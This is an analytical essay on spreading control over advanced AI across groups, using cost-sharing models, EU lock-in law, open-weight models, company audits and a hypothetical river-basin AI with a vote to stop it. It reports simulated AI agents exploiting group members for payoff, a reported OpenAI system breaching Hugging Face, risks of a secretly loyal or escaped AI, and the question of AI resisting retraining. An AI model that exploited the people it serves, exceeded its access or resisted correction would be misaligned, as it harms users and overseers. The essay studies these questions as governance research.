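Suppose a group pays a fixed cost κ (kappa) each round, such as the rent on a pump, and splits it equally among its m members, including the centre. Every member except the centre also bears a cost ℓ from giving up control over their own decisions. Someone who stays alone pays all of κ. Joining is worthwhile if κ/m + ℓ is no more than κ, which means

m ≥ κ / (κ − ℓ)

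In the paper's main example, κ is 1 and ℓ is 0.6. The answer is 2.5, so the smallest worthwhile group has 3 members.

The centre can exploit a member, for instance by giving them less water than they are due. It gains d per round by doing this, and the member cannot leave until L rounds have passed. After each round, the arrangement continues with probability δ. The centre's expected gain is d(1 − δ^L)/(1 − δ), or about 1.96 if d is 0.4, L is 5 and δ is 0.99.

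If the member then leaves, the centre's own share of the cost rises from κ/m to κ/(m − 1) in every later round, an increase of κ/(m(m − 1)). Exploitation does not pay if the expected loss from this increase is at least as large as the gain. That condition simplifies to

m(m − 1) ≤ ακδ^L / (d(1 − δ^L))

where α (alpha) is the chance that an exploited member notices and leaves. If α is 1, the right-hand side is about 48.5. Seven times six is 42 and eight times seven is 56, so the largest accountable size is 7.

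| Group size | Cost per round to an honestly treated member | Centre's gain from exploiting one member | Centre's later loss if that member leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.10 | 1.96 | 47.5 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 1.96 | 15.8 |
| 7 | 0.74 | 1.96 | 2.26 |
| 8 | 0.73 | 1.96 | 1.70 |
| 30 | 0.63 | 1.96 | 0.11 |

A single group of 30 would burden its members least if its centre were honest, but the centre would have almost no reason to be honest. Dividing 30 agents into groups of 3 to 7 requires 5 to 10 centres.

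### How lock-in and detection change the limits

The next table changes one number at a time. The 50-round case is not in the paper, but follows from its formula.

| Change from the main example | Smallest worthwhile size | Largest accountable size | Centres needed for 30 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 7 | 5 to 10 |
| Exploited members leave half the time | 3 | 5 | 6 to 10 |
| Exploited members leave a quarter of the time | 3 | 4 | 8 to 10 |
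| Members can leave after every round | 3 | 16 | 2 to 10 |
| Members cannot leave for 20 rounds | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| Members cannot leave for 50 rounds | 3 | 2 | No number works |
| Giving up control costs 0.9 | 10 | 7 | No number works |
| The shared cost is 1.5 | 2 | 9 | 4 to 15 |

Long lock-in does the most damage here, because when it lasts 35 rounds or more, every group large enough to be worth joining is too large for one member's exit to restrain the centre.

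In the last row, a more expensive pump widens the range of workable sizes, but this result assumes that exploited members still leave. In a group of nine with a shared cost of 1.5, an exploited member pays about 1.17 per round but would pay 1.5 alone, so they would stay unless another group took them in. Advanced AI is far too expensive for most people to build alone, so their protection depends on having another centre to join.

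### Thirty agents choosing their own centres

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues then ran ten simulations of 30 AI agents, using GPT-6 Luna. Five began with one centre in charge of everyone and five with every agent independent. Each simulation lasted 20 periods of five rounds. Between periods, agents could leave a group, join another or volunteer to lead one. Members who were exploited always noticed and had to leave at the end of the period, but centres could recruit others, and former members could often return later.

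In 117 of the 200 periods, at least two groups of 3 to 7 members existed at the same time, which meets the paper's definition of polycentric. That definition is generous, since agents spent only 25 to 29 percent of their time in groups of that size, and some groups grew to 14. The groups never stabilised. They grew because larger groups were cheaper, lost members after the centre exploited them, and then formed again.

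Sharing costs made the agents better off in total than if they had all stayed alone, but the centres took about 92 percent of the gain in runs that began with independent agents and 104 percent in runs that began with one centre. The 104 percent figure means that the other members together were slightly worse off than if they had never joined. After the first period, centres were exploiting members 42 percent of the time in the first set of runs and 53 percent in the second.

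The researchers also gave a larger model, GPT-6 Sol, 1,988 decisions that Luna's centres had faced. Sol chose to exploit additional members in 42 percent of them and Luna in 32 percent. In groups of more than seven, the figures were 44 and 28 percent. When only Sol chose to exploit members, its written explanations mostly cited newcomers or returning members who would replace those who left, while Luna's cited the higher costs after members left. These explanations may not be the real causes of the decisions. Sol never ran its own groups, so nobody knows how they would have developed.

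The instructions told every agent to maximize its own payoff and called exploitation "alternative treatment". The simulations therefore show how agents respond to an incentive, and are weak evidence of whether an AI assistant would cheat the people it works for. Even so, centres in small groups had a strong incentive not to exploit, and Luna still chose exploitation in 21 percent of its decisions in groups of 3 to 7.

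### If someone takes the leaver's place

Sol's reasoning points to the model's most important assumption, that nobody ever replaces a member who leaves. With the paper's numbers, a departed member's place in a group of seven has to stay empty for about 200 rounds before the loss outweighs the gain from exploitation. In a group of three, 14 rounds are enough. If a replacement arrives after only five rounds, exploitation yields a net gain in every group of three or more, and the range of workable sizes disappears.

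The model also assumes that members leave one at a time. If everyone instead left whenever the centre exploited anyone, the centre would have to bear the whole cost alone. The largest size at which it stays accountable would then rise from 7 to 48, even if it exploited every member before they left. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues suggest collective exit, reputation, audits and legal penalties as possible ways to keep larger groups accountable, but did not test them. They cite an experiment by Chávez and colleagues in which members of Chilean fisheries often formed one large group when monitoring was cheap and formed many smaller ones without monitoring. This fits the idea that people trust a large group only if they can detect cheating, but it does not test the model directly.

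Third, the model assumes that the centre shares costs with its members, whereas an AI company sells subscriptions. If the company earns the same profit on every customer, losing one costs it the same whether it has a thousand customers or a million, so size no longer appears in the formula. New arrivals don't make up for the loss either, unless the company is short of capacity and has other customers waiting.

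With the paper's other numbers unchanged, the company would behave honestly if its profit on a customer were at least 5 percent of what it could take from that customer by cheating. This minimum rises to 21 percent if cheated customers leave only a quarter of the time, and to 65 percent if they cannot leave for 50 rounds. Accountable size is therefore more useful for judging a cooperative, or an AI service that several towns share, than for judging a commercial supplier, though lock-in and detection matter for both.

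### What European law does about lock-in

The European Union's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives customers of cloud services a right to switch providers. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), most companies that sell software or computing over the internet have to comply, though there are exceptions for trial versions and services built mainly for one customer. The Act would probably cover many hosted AI services.

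A provider can demand at most two months' notice. The move should usually take 30 days but can take up to seven months in exceptional cases, as Deloitte Legal explains. If each round in the model is a month, the largest size at which a centre stays accountable is 9 when a customer needs three months to leave and 5 when the customer needs nine. If a customer cannot get out of a three-year contract, no size works. These sizes come from an invented example, so only their direction means much.

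Long contracts are still legal. A provider can charge a "proportionate" fee for ending one early, and the law firm RPC points out that the Act does not define the term. This is a serious gap, because a high enough fee would keep a customer from leaving before the contract ends.

Portability means that customers can take their data to another provider. The European Commission's *Data Act explained* says that this covers what they put into a service and what came out of it, but not the provider's trade secrets. A canal association could take its gauge readings and old forecasts to a new supplier, but probably not the forecasting model the old supplier trained on them. The new supplier might need several seasons to forecast as well, and until then the association would run its gates on poorer forecasts.

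Interoperability means that different companies' systems can work together. The Act requires software providers to offer open interfaces, so the association should not have to replace its gate controls when it changes its forecaster. Providers of basic computing have a stricter duty to help customers get comparable results from a new supplier of the same type.

From 12 January 2027, EU rules bar cloud providers from charging customers for the switch itself. Other costs will remain, including the customer's own work to move its systems (Nordqvist, 2026, *EU cloud switching fees end in January*).

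### Noticing that a service is cheating

The right to leave doesn't help customers who don't know they have a reason to leave. In the model, α is the chance that a customer notices such a reason multiplied by the chance that they leave after noticing. If each is one half, α is a quarter and the largest accountable size is 4. If leaving becomes so easy that everyone who notices leaves, the size rises only to 5. A size of 7 also requires customers to notice at least 87 percent of the time.

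Cheating by an AI service can be hard to notice. If an assistant recommends the seed merchant that pays it a commission, the farmer sees a plausible recommendation and can't tell from it what an honest one would have been. One way to find out is to ask a second service. The text of the Act in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter VI* requires providers to remove obstacles to using several services at once, where relevant. But Nordqvist notes that providers may still charge for moving data between services used in parallel, which makes such comparisons more expensive. Comparisons also reveal less if both services run on the same model and share its errors.

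Easier switching helps members leave an exploitative centre, but in groups that share costs it also helps the centre recruit replacements. In the simulations, agents could not see how a centre had treated anyone else, so newcomers joined without knowing why others had left. Published complaints or audits would give them a reason to stay away, so portability is likely to work much better alongside some public record of how each centre behaves.

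Competition law can put further duties on the largest suppliers. In December 2026 the European Commission designated Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services as gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act, a law for very large platforms. The two companies will have to end fees for moving data out and other forms of lock-in, according to IO+'s *EU forces AWS and Azure to end vendor lock-in* (2026). It is too early to see results. Competition law can also block mergers between suppliers. This may matter more in the long run, because a right to switch is useless if only one supplier is left.

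### How far behind the open models are

Someone who leaves a commercial AI service can use a rival or run an open-weight model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared the best open models with the best publicly available commercial ones by measuring how long ago the commercial models had reached the same scores. On 3 December 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and the best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

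The gap between open and closed models depends on the task. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts it at about 4.4 months, measured by the length of task the models can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts it at six to seven months for hacking and computer security. Raschka adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, so the gap between what the public can use and what the companies have could be wider.

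For most purposes, independence is worth a delay of a few months. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that open models can now do many of the coding and agent tasks that earned Anthropic its revenue. Some useful models are small enough to store on a phone. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from such a model without any signal.

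A town could also run larger models. Meta's Muse Spark Open runs on two Mac Studio desktop computers, according to Patience (2026), in *Patience on AI*. A town could keep them in its water office, though they would probably serve only a few people at once. Patience also argues that open models limit what the leading companies can charge, even if few customers switch. That protects people better against high prices, which they can see, than against hidden cheating.

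Security is the main exception. A town that uses an open model to find weaknesses in its water system may be half a year behind an attacker with access to the best commercial one.

This alternative also lasts only as long as companies keep publishing new models. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out, and the gap grew by a day every day after that. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. A ban could not easily remove copies people had already downloaded, but those copies would steadily fall behind.

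### Eighteen days without Fable

The US order that led Anthropic to switch off its two most advanced models in June 2026 tested these alternatives. The shutdown lasted 18 days, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). The company's older models kept working, as Catenaa reported at the time, so most customers could fall back on a slightly worse model without changing supplier.

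Moving to the closest American rival would have been harder because the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its newest model to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Two competing suppliers can still be a single point of failure if one government can restrict both. Before the general release, Washington let Anthropic restore one of the models to more than 100 American companies and agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*), while foreign customers had to wait.

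Shen (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine*, described the shutdown as an opening for Chinese companies. Some American firms had already moved. A Chinese-language column by 王 (2026), *中国大模型的集体隐形出海*, says that the coding company Cursor, the legal AI company Harvey and Thomson Reuters all began building on Chinese open models within about six months. Cursor did so in March, so the June order cannot explain its choice. The column partly attributes these moves to fear that a supplier will raise its prices or start selling a competing product. The column is a weak source, but it describes the kind of exit the model requires, by customers large enough that a supplier would notice losing them.

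### States and the supply of chips

States have a harder time leaving, because they need chips as well as models. When the European Union joined Pax Silica, a US-led alliance on AI supply chains, in June 2026, its officials asked for guaranteed access to American chips and models. Reiners (2026) says in *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears* that they did not get it. Reiners thinks Europeans exaggerate the danger of a deliberate cut-off, since it would hurt some of America's most profitable companies and Washington has other ways to pressure its allies.

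That is a reasonable forecast, but it means Europe is relying on American self-interest rather than on having an alternative. China's position in 2025 shows the difference an alternative can make. Reiners explains that the US government relaxed its controls on selling Nvidia chips to China because it reasoned that Chinese buyers would otherwise turn to Huawei.

A state that owns chips can run open models on them through a shutdown of any length. It must buy more chips to expand or to train a leading model of its own, and a few American companies hold most of the world's AI computing capacity. The strongest open models come from China, which the EU now treats as a "systemic rival". Adopting them may therefore replace one dependence with another, though a downloaded model is harder to withdraw than a rented one.

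The EU and Canada are considering working together to bargain with Washington and look for other suppliers. The model gives some support for this, since a large centre that would lose little if one member left may have to respond when several threaten to leave together. But the threat will have little effect until they have found another supplier for the chips.

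## 2024 to 2026: institutional designs for dividing control over advanced AI

Europe would have even less room to bargain if Washington merged the leading American AI companies into one project. Some proposals for governing AI would do roughly that by creating a single state-backed project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares such a merger with leaving several companies in competition. The prospect of less racing between companies favors a merger, but the risk of abuse of power counts against it, and merging could either strengthen or weaken security.

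### One state-backed project or several

Companies that fear being overtaken have a reason to skimp on safety. Merging them into one project would remove most of that pressure, though teams inside the project might still compete. But rivalry can also improve safety, because a company gains by exposing faults in a competitor's system or selling a safer one. Regulators could restrain several companies without merging them.

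The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling the companies' chips might lengthen the American lead, which would give the project more time to slow down once its systems became dangerous. But China might respond by pooling its own chips or blockading Taiwan. A government that had merged its companies to beat China might also find it politically hard to pause.

Anyone who steals a model's weights, the trained numbers that make it work, gets the model without paying to train it. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and could use the government's best protection, but would also be a more tempting target. Forethought expects that China, already among those most capable of stealing weights, would try much harder to steal them from a single project. Combining projects would therefore do more to keep weights from weaker groups than from China.

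The main argument against a merger is that it would make abuse of power easier. With several projects, each company decides what to build and sell, and the government sets limits from outside. In a merged project, officials and managers would decide together, and no rival would have both the expertise and the motive to expose them. Someone could more easily make the AI secretly loyal to a particular person or group. The project would also have less reason to sell its best systems to the public. Its designers could add oversight boards or let private firms resell its models, but the project could later drop these arrangements without losing customers to a competitor. Forethought's best guess is that a merger would do more harm than good, though it calls this very uncertain.

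Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis suggests another argument for merging, since every extra project is another chance to build an AI that escapes control. If each of five competing companies has a 2 percent chance of building one, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one does is 9.6 percent. A single project under less pressure might have a 1 percent chance. If an escaped AI and a permanent seizure of power are equally bad, merging is then worthwhile unless it raises the risk of a seizure by more than 8.6 percentage points.

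But the companies use similar methods, so they would probably make similar mistakes. If all five succeed or fail together, their combined risk is only 2 percent, and merging is justified only if it adds no more than one percentage point of risk from a seizure. Correlated error therefore strengthens the case for divided power here, although it usually weakens it.

Nobody has tried merging advanced AI projects, so all of these claims are forecasts. Keeping several projects lets customers switch between them and leaves outsiders who can expose abuse, but it also leads to more racing.

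Several governments could also jointly own one project. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* includes a draft treaty, which it describes as unfinished. In a Forethought podcast, Hadshar discusses Intelsat, the US-led consortium that governments founded in 1964 to run communications satellites, as a possible model. Shared ownership would divide votes within the project, but the project would still have no rival. A government that lost a vote could withdraw its money, but it would then have no AGI.

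### Doctors, insurers and public buyers

Most decisions about AI concern how people use it. Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails* proposes leaving these decisions to existing bodies. A medical licensing body could refuse to certify practices that use tools its members consider unsafe. Malpractice insurers could charge more to clinicians who ignore professional norms, and public buyers could reject systems that fall short of a professional body's standards. A higher level, involving one or more governments, would handle the security of frontier models and set thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

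This design is meant to preserve local knowledge. Oncologists learn how an AI behaves in cancer care by using it with patients, so a central regulator cannot have that knowledge in advance. The design may also limit the damage from errors, because a bad rule for cancer care does not apply to schools or courts. And it makes developers depend on the cooperation of many bodies they do not control.

The Cosmos Institute takes the layered structure from Valencia, Spain, where farmers' associations allocate water along each canal. Above them, a tribunal has met outside the cathedral every Thursday for at least five centuries to settle disputes between communities. This structure fits AI less well because the tribunal's judges are farmers themselves and canals are easy to inspect, whereas a public authority that sets thresholds for dangerous AI may have to learn about the danger from the companies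 it regulates.

A reader of the essay raised a more serious objection. Farmers who govern a canal benefit from its water and suffer if it fails, but taxi drivers asked to judge driverless cars have no such balance of interests. They may call the cars unsafe when their real concern is losing their jobs.

The essay's partial answer is that no single body should have the whole decision. Suppose a radiologists' board refuses to certify an AI that reads scans well. Hospitals want lower costs and insurers want fewer missed tumours, so both have reason to challenge the refusal. But if certification is compulsory, neither can overrule the board. Any one body can then keep a useful tool out, which harms patients. The board would need to publish its tests, and some outside body would need the power to reverse its decision.

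Licensing bodies, insurers and public buyers already exist, so the design is partly in place. However, the essay gives no example of one of them making an AI developer change a model. It also concedes that controls on use cannot break up the small group of companies that build frontier AI. A hospital that rejects one supplier's model still has only a few others to choose from. If every profession demanded its own tests, small developers might leave the market, leaving even fewer suppliers.

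### Community rules and community-owned systems

Professional bodies decide where people may use an AI. In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025), Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues focus more on how an AI should behave once people use it. They reject the assumption that reasonable people would agree on one ethics if they talked for long enough. They treat lasting disagreement as normal and propose that AI adapt to its setting, that communities adjust its rules, that the rules keep changing, and that several overlapping authorities govern them.

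A comedy forum and a grief support group, for example, could give the same assistant opposite rules about jokes. Each knows its own members, and a bad rule in one would not affect the other. Members who dislike a rule could leave, if another community would accept them.

Problems arise where communities meet or where their members disagree. If one village tells its AI to bargain hard and a neighbouring village tells its AI to expect politeness, somebody has to decide which rules apply between them. A local majority could tell the assistant to mock a minority or report on it. Ostrom's worry about local tyrannies applies here, and her remedy would be a minimum set of protections for everyone that no community can remove. Communities would have to agree on that minimum, which brings back some of the disagreement that Leibo and colleagues wanted to avoid.

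The Cosmos Institute criticizes similar proposals for failing to say who belongs to a community. People who attend meetings about AI are often activists, academics and professionals, so a vocal minority can take over. This is less of a problem for a canal association, which has a list of members, than for a group such as "people affected by hiring software".

Early trials have given the public only a little control. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organization, asked roughly 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, and Anthropic trained an experimental model on the resulting rules. The exercise showed that a developer can turn public votes into training rules. But it produced one set of rules from one national sample, and Anthropic decided whether to use them. Even if each community wrote its own rules, their AI systems would still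 tend to share errors if they all used the same underlying model.

Communities could also own the systems. In October 2026 the Decentralization Research Center published *Alternatives to Concentrated AI*, by Samuel Vance-Law and Kyle Bligen, which maps nearly thirty working systems, institutions and standards. Vance-Law and Bligen conducted 36 interviews and included three case studies by organizations that build such systems, among them the Ethereum Foundation, which supports a blockchain network. They conclude that chip manufacturing and frontier-scale training remain concentrated but working alternatives exist everywhere else, and that these alternatives can be useful without matching the frontier.

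This supports the earlier point that a town can run a good enough model itself. It is weaker evidence that the alternatives do well, because builders have reason to describe their own projects favorably and the people behind failed projects are harder to interview. The early case studies of commons had the same problem. The mapped projects also leave the main danger in place, because a group that wanted to seize power would look for frontier models and large numbers of chips, and those remain concentrated.

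### Separating powers inside an AI company

If frontier training stays in a few companies, it matters how each divides authority internally. Mann (2026), in *Why AI Needs a Separation of Powers*, objects to letting one algorithm define its own rules, carry them out and judge the results. The same objection applies to the company behind the algorithm. The company could have one group write the model's rules, another train the model, and a third test it, with the power to block its release.

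A chief executive who wanted a secretly loyal model would then need help from all three groups, and needing their cooperation preserves some restraint on the executive. The design slows releases. It fails if the chief executive can dismiss anyone who objects, or if AI takes over the work of all three groups.

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed an accord at the White House that adopts part of this design. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) describes the accord's four layers. Each company monitors its models, an internal team checks the monitoring, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work, and an independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure the problems get fixed.

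President Trump told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). He also said that AI firms should police themselves, which is a different design. If OpenAI's engineers could inspect Google's models and publish what they found, each company would have an outside check with the expertise to find faults. But the reported terms commit the companies only to regular meetings on standards, and each company's audit reports go to its own board.

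Government auditors in the Javanese road trial read their findings aloud to the villagers. Under the accord, the company hires the auditor, and the reported terms do not require anyone to publish the findings.

Company accounts have some value to shareholders even though companies hire their own auditors, but financial auditors work under long-established standards of independence. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who qualifies as an AI auditor or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a company's safety controls and then certify them, or agree to leave the worst risks out of its review. Desai's company sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from stricter rules, but the accord does leave these questions open.

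According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), the companies agreed in December to hire their auditors and form their internal teams by the end of that month. They are to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee by the same date. The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. It is too early to know whether the audits will find anything.

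Meta has already tried a more independent arrangement for its social networks. Its Oversight Board can overturn the company's decisions about individual posts, though Meta may decline the Board's broader recommendations. This is much less power than a board would need to stop the release of a model. Two days after the accord, the Oversight Board published an open letter, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026), arguing for independent oversight of AI companies.

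Courts can check AI companies without the companies' permission. After an OpenAI system breached Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, a class action accused OpenAI of breaking a computer fraud law. According to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the plaintiffs argue that the company cannot excuse itself by saying the AI acted autonomously. Duball also cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months earlier. If the report is right, employees had the relevant knowledge but could not make anyone act on it. Because lawsuits usually come after the harm, they can deter carelessness but are little use against someone who has already seized power.

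### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside evaluators depend on what employees feel free to tell them. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026). The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests ahead of safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. OpenAI says the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out.

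The public accounts do not establish which side is right. A company has legitimate secrets, including security flaws that an attacker could use. But the design has a weakness either way, because the company that METR evaluates also decides what its staff may tell METR and punishes those who go too far. The three wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. A better rule would let named employees speak to a named evaluator about specified subjects, and have someone outside the company decide whether they had broken the rule. The company would lose some control over its secrets under this rule.

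### Whether careful companies survive competition

Separating powers is expensive, so a company that does it may lose business to one that does not. *From Firms to Computation* applies the Price equation from evolutionary biology to this kind of problem. The equation splits the change in a trait across an industry into the change that comes from some companies growing faster than others and the change inside each company.

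For example, suppose two equally large companies use many AI agents. In the careful company 80 percent of the agents follow the safety rules, and in the careless one 20 percent do, so the average is 50 percent. Managers at both companies make 10 percent more copies of agents that cut corners, because those agents finish sooner. If nothing else differs, the average falls to 47.6 percent after one round. To keep it at 50 percent, the careful company's business would have to grow by an extra 17 percent in that round.

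The company could also punish corner-cutting. If mild penalties reduced the advantage of cutting corners from 10 percent to 2 percent, the careful company would need only about 3 percent extra growth. Internal rules and outside pressure therefore support each other. Insurers and public buyers who reward careful companies could supply that growth, but only if they can tell which companies are careful, which again requires an audit they can trust.

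### Competitors who agree to slow down

Companies might avoid the problem by all agreeing to go slower. But on 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. The Associated Press article *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (September 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said safety work did not have to wait for one. Eleven days after the suit, the same companies signed the accord, which commits them to regular meetings on safety standards.

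Competition law keeps AI companies independent, but companies that face a common danger need to agree on a limit, as Hardin's herders did. Such an agreement could both prevent a disaster and let the companies overcharge their customers, just as a monopoly over Indonesian logging permits would have saved trees and kept bribes high.

It would be safer for a public body to set the limit, apply it to newcomers as well, and publish the reasons. The companies would still compete on everything else, so customers could switch between them. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered a question about this opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would let companies discuss test methods and security flaws with less fear of being sued. It would offer less protection for an agreement to pause, because that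 limits what the companies sell.

### AI that refuses to help seize power

Developers can also try to build AI that refuses to help people seize power illegitimately. *Claude's Constitution* asks Claude to see itself as one of the "many hands" that such seizures have historically needed. It absolutely forbids Claude from helping anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society. In less extreme cases, it tells Claude to consider whether people are gaining power fairly and openly, and whether courts, elections or the press can still check them. OpenAI's *Model Spec*, its published rules for how its models should behave, commits the company not to let its models be used for mass surveillance or to erode participation in civic life.

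Such refusals may block a lawful emergency order, because a model has information about only part of a situation. A plotter can also avoid refusal by dividing a plan into harmless-looking tasks and giving each one to a different copy of the model.

Having many suppliers weakens this design. If a plotter has access to one model that refuses 90 percent of the time, he has a 10 percent chance of getting help. If he can try five equally capable models that each refuse 90 percent of the time, independently, his chance is 41 percent. The freedom to switch suppliers, which protects a village from a supplier that cheats it, also lets a plotter try another model when one refuses. With an open-weight model, he can try to train the refusal away. Refusal therefore works best if every frontier developer adopts it, which is an argument for a common rule at the higher level.

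Published rules also don't prove that a model will follow them. The most important test would be whether the model still refuses when the order appears to come from its developer. Outside evaluators would have to run that test, since the developer is the one under suspicion.

Letting one company write these rules concentrates power to a considerable extent. A few employees choose a text that shapes how a model answers millions of people, none of whom voted for it. Publishing the rules, including rules against helping the company itself, is still better than keeping them secret or having none. Rival companies also write different rules, so no single text governs all AI.

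Who can change the rules matters more. In a federal system, no centre can change the division of power alone, but Anthropic can change its own division of power without anyone else's agreement, and its constitution tells Claude not to resist retraining, even when Claude disagrees. But an AI that fought retraining to keep its principles would be a centre of power that nobody could correct, and its principles might be wrong.

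A better solution would be to leave the AI correctable but make it harder for the developer to change its rule against seizures of power on its own. For example, the developer could need the consent of two outside bodies to weaken the rule, and evaluators could then check that the trained model still follows it. The American constitution limits amendments in a similar way. However, mistakes in the rule would also be slow to fix. Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's rules give outsiders such a veto.

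### An AI for one river basin

The invented river basin, with its hill villages, three canals, town and fishers, could combine these designs. Suppose an AI can forecast the river's flow and estimate from satellite images how dry each field is. A water ministry could let the AI run every gate. The following arrangement would use the AI's forecasts without giving it or the ministry control of the whole river.

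| Decision | Who decides | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|
| Planting dates, turns between ditches, fines | Each canal association | Advises, using a system the association chose and can replace |
| Small weekly changes to each canal's share | The basin's AI, up to 10 percent either way | Decides and publishes its reasons |
| Larger changes | The basin council, by vote | Forecasts the effects |
| Minimum water for drinking and fish | A charter that needs every group's consent to change | Measures the flow |
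| Complaints against an association or the council | The court | Supplies its records |

Planting dates and fines stay local because the farmers know their fields and neighbours, and because a mistake affects mainly one canal. If pests cross between canals, the associations can agree on common planting dates, as the subaks do. The river has to be divided at the basin level because any water one canal takes is lost to the people downstream.

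The agreed shares should be portions of the actual flow. Suppose the river normally carries 100 units a day. The town gets 5 and the fish need 15, which leaves 80 for the three canals, divided into 32, 28 and 20. In a drought the flow falls to 60. If the canals had rights to fixed amounts, the first two would take all 60 and leave nothing for the third, the town or the fish. If the town and the fish instead keep their minimum and the canals divide the remaining 40 in the same proportions, the canals get 16, 14 and 10. China's fixed grain quotas in 1959 lacked this adjustment.

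Under the 10 percent limit, a bad forecast in a normal week can reduce the first canal's supply by at most 3.2 units a day before anyone votes. The limit keeps errors small, but it will sometimes waste water. If the third canal's seedlings are dying while the others can wait, the best choice might be to double its supply at once, but the AI would have to ask the council first.

Any association should be able to take back control of its own gates at any time without giving a reason. It would then receive its agreed share of each day's flow, so it could not gain extra water in a drought by leaving. Its neighbours could read a gauge to check whether it kept to its share. If the AI's supplier withdrew the service, as Anthropic had to in June 2026, all three canals would return to the agreed shares.

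The six groups would also need a way to stop the basin's AI for everyone. The table assumes that each group's delegate would recognize a serious fault and vote to stop the system 70 percent of the time, and would wrongly vote to stop a sound system in 5 percent of months. It also assumes that the delegates judge independently.

| Votes needed to stop the AI | Chance of stopping a faulty system | Chance of stopping a sound one in a given month |
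|---|---|---|
| 1 of 6 | 99.9% | 26% |
| 2 of 6 | 98.9% | 3.3% |
| 3 of 6 | 93% | 0.2% |
| 4 of 6 | 74% | 0.01% |

Two votes seem about right for stopping the AI, because an unnecessary stop only returns the canals to their agreed shares temporarily. Restarting it could require four votes, so that two groups cannot do so against the wishes of the rest. Stopping during a flood might be dangerous, so the council should agree on emergency gate settings in advance. Neither the ministry nor the supplier should be able to move the gates remotely, but either could ask the council or the court to stop the AI.

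These figures depend on the delegates having different information. If all six read the same faulty gauge, they would all miss the fault. At least two associations should keep their own gauges and use a forecasting model from another supplier. Each association should also run its gates by hand for a week every year. The harvest might suffer slightly, but people would remember how, and the ministry could not assume the canals would run without them.

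Bali and Valencia have precedents for the layers of this arrangement, but not for the AI. The arrangement would also need protection from the state, because a legislature could abolish the council or put an official in charge of it, as happened to the Himalayan forest councils in 2001. Legal title to the water would make that harder, as it has for Indigenous land in the Amazon, but the associations would still need a court willing to enforce that title against the government.
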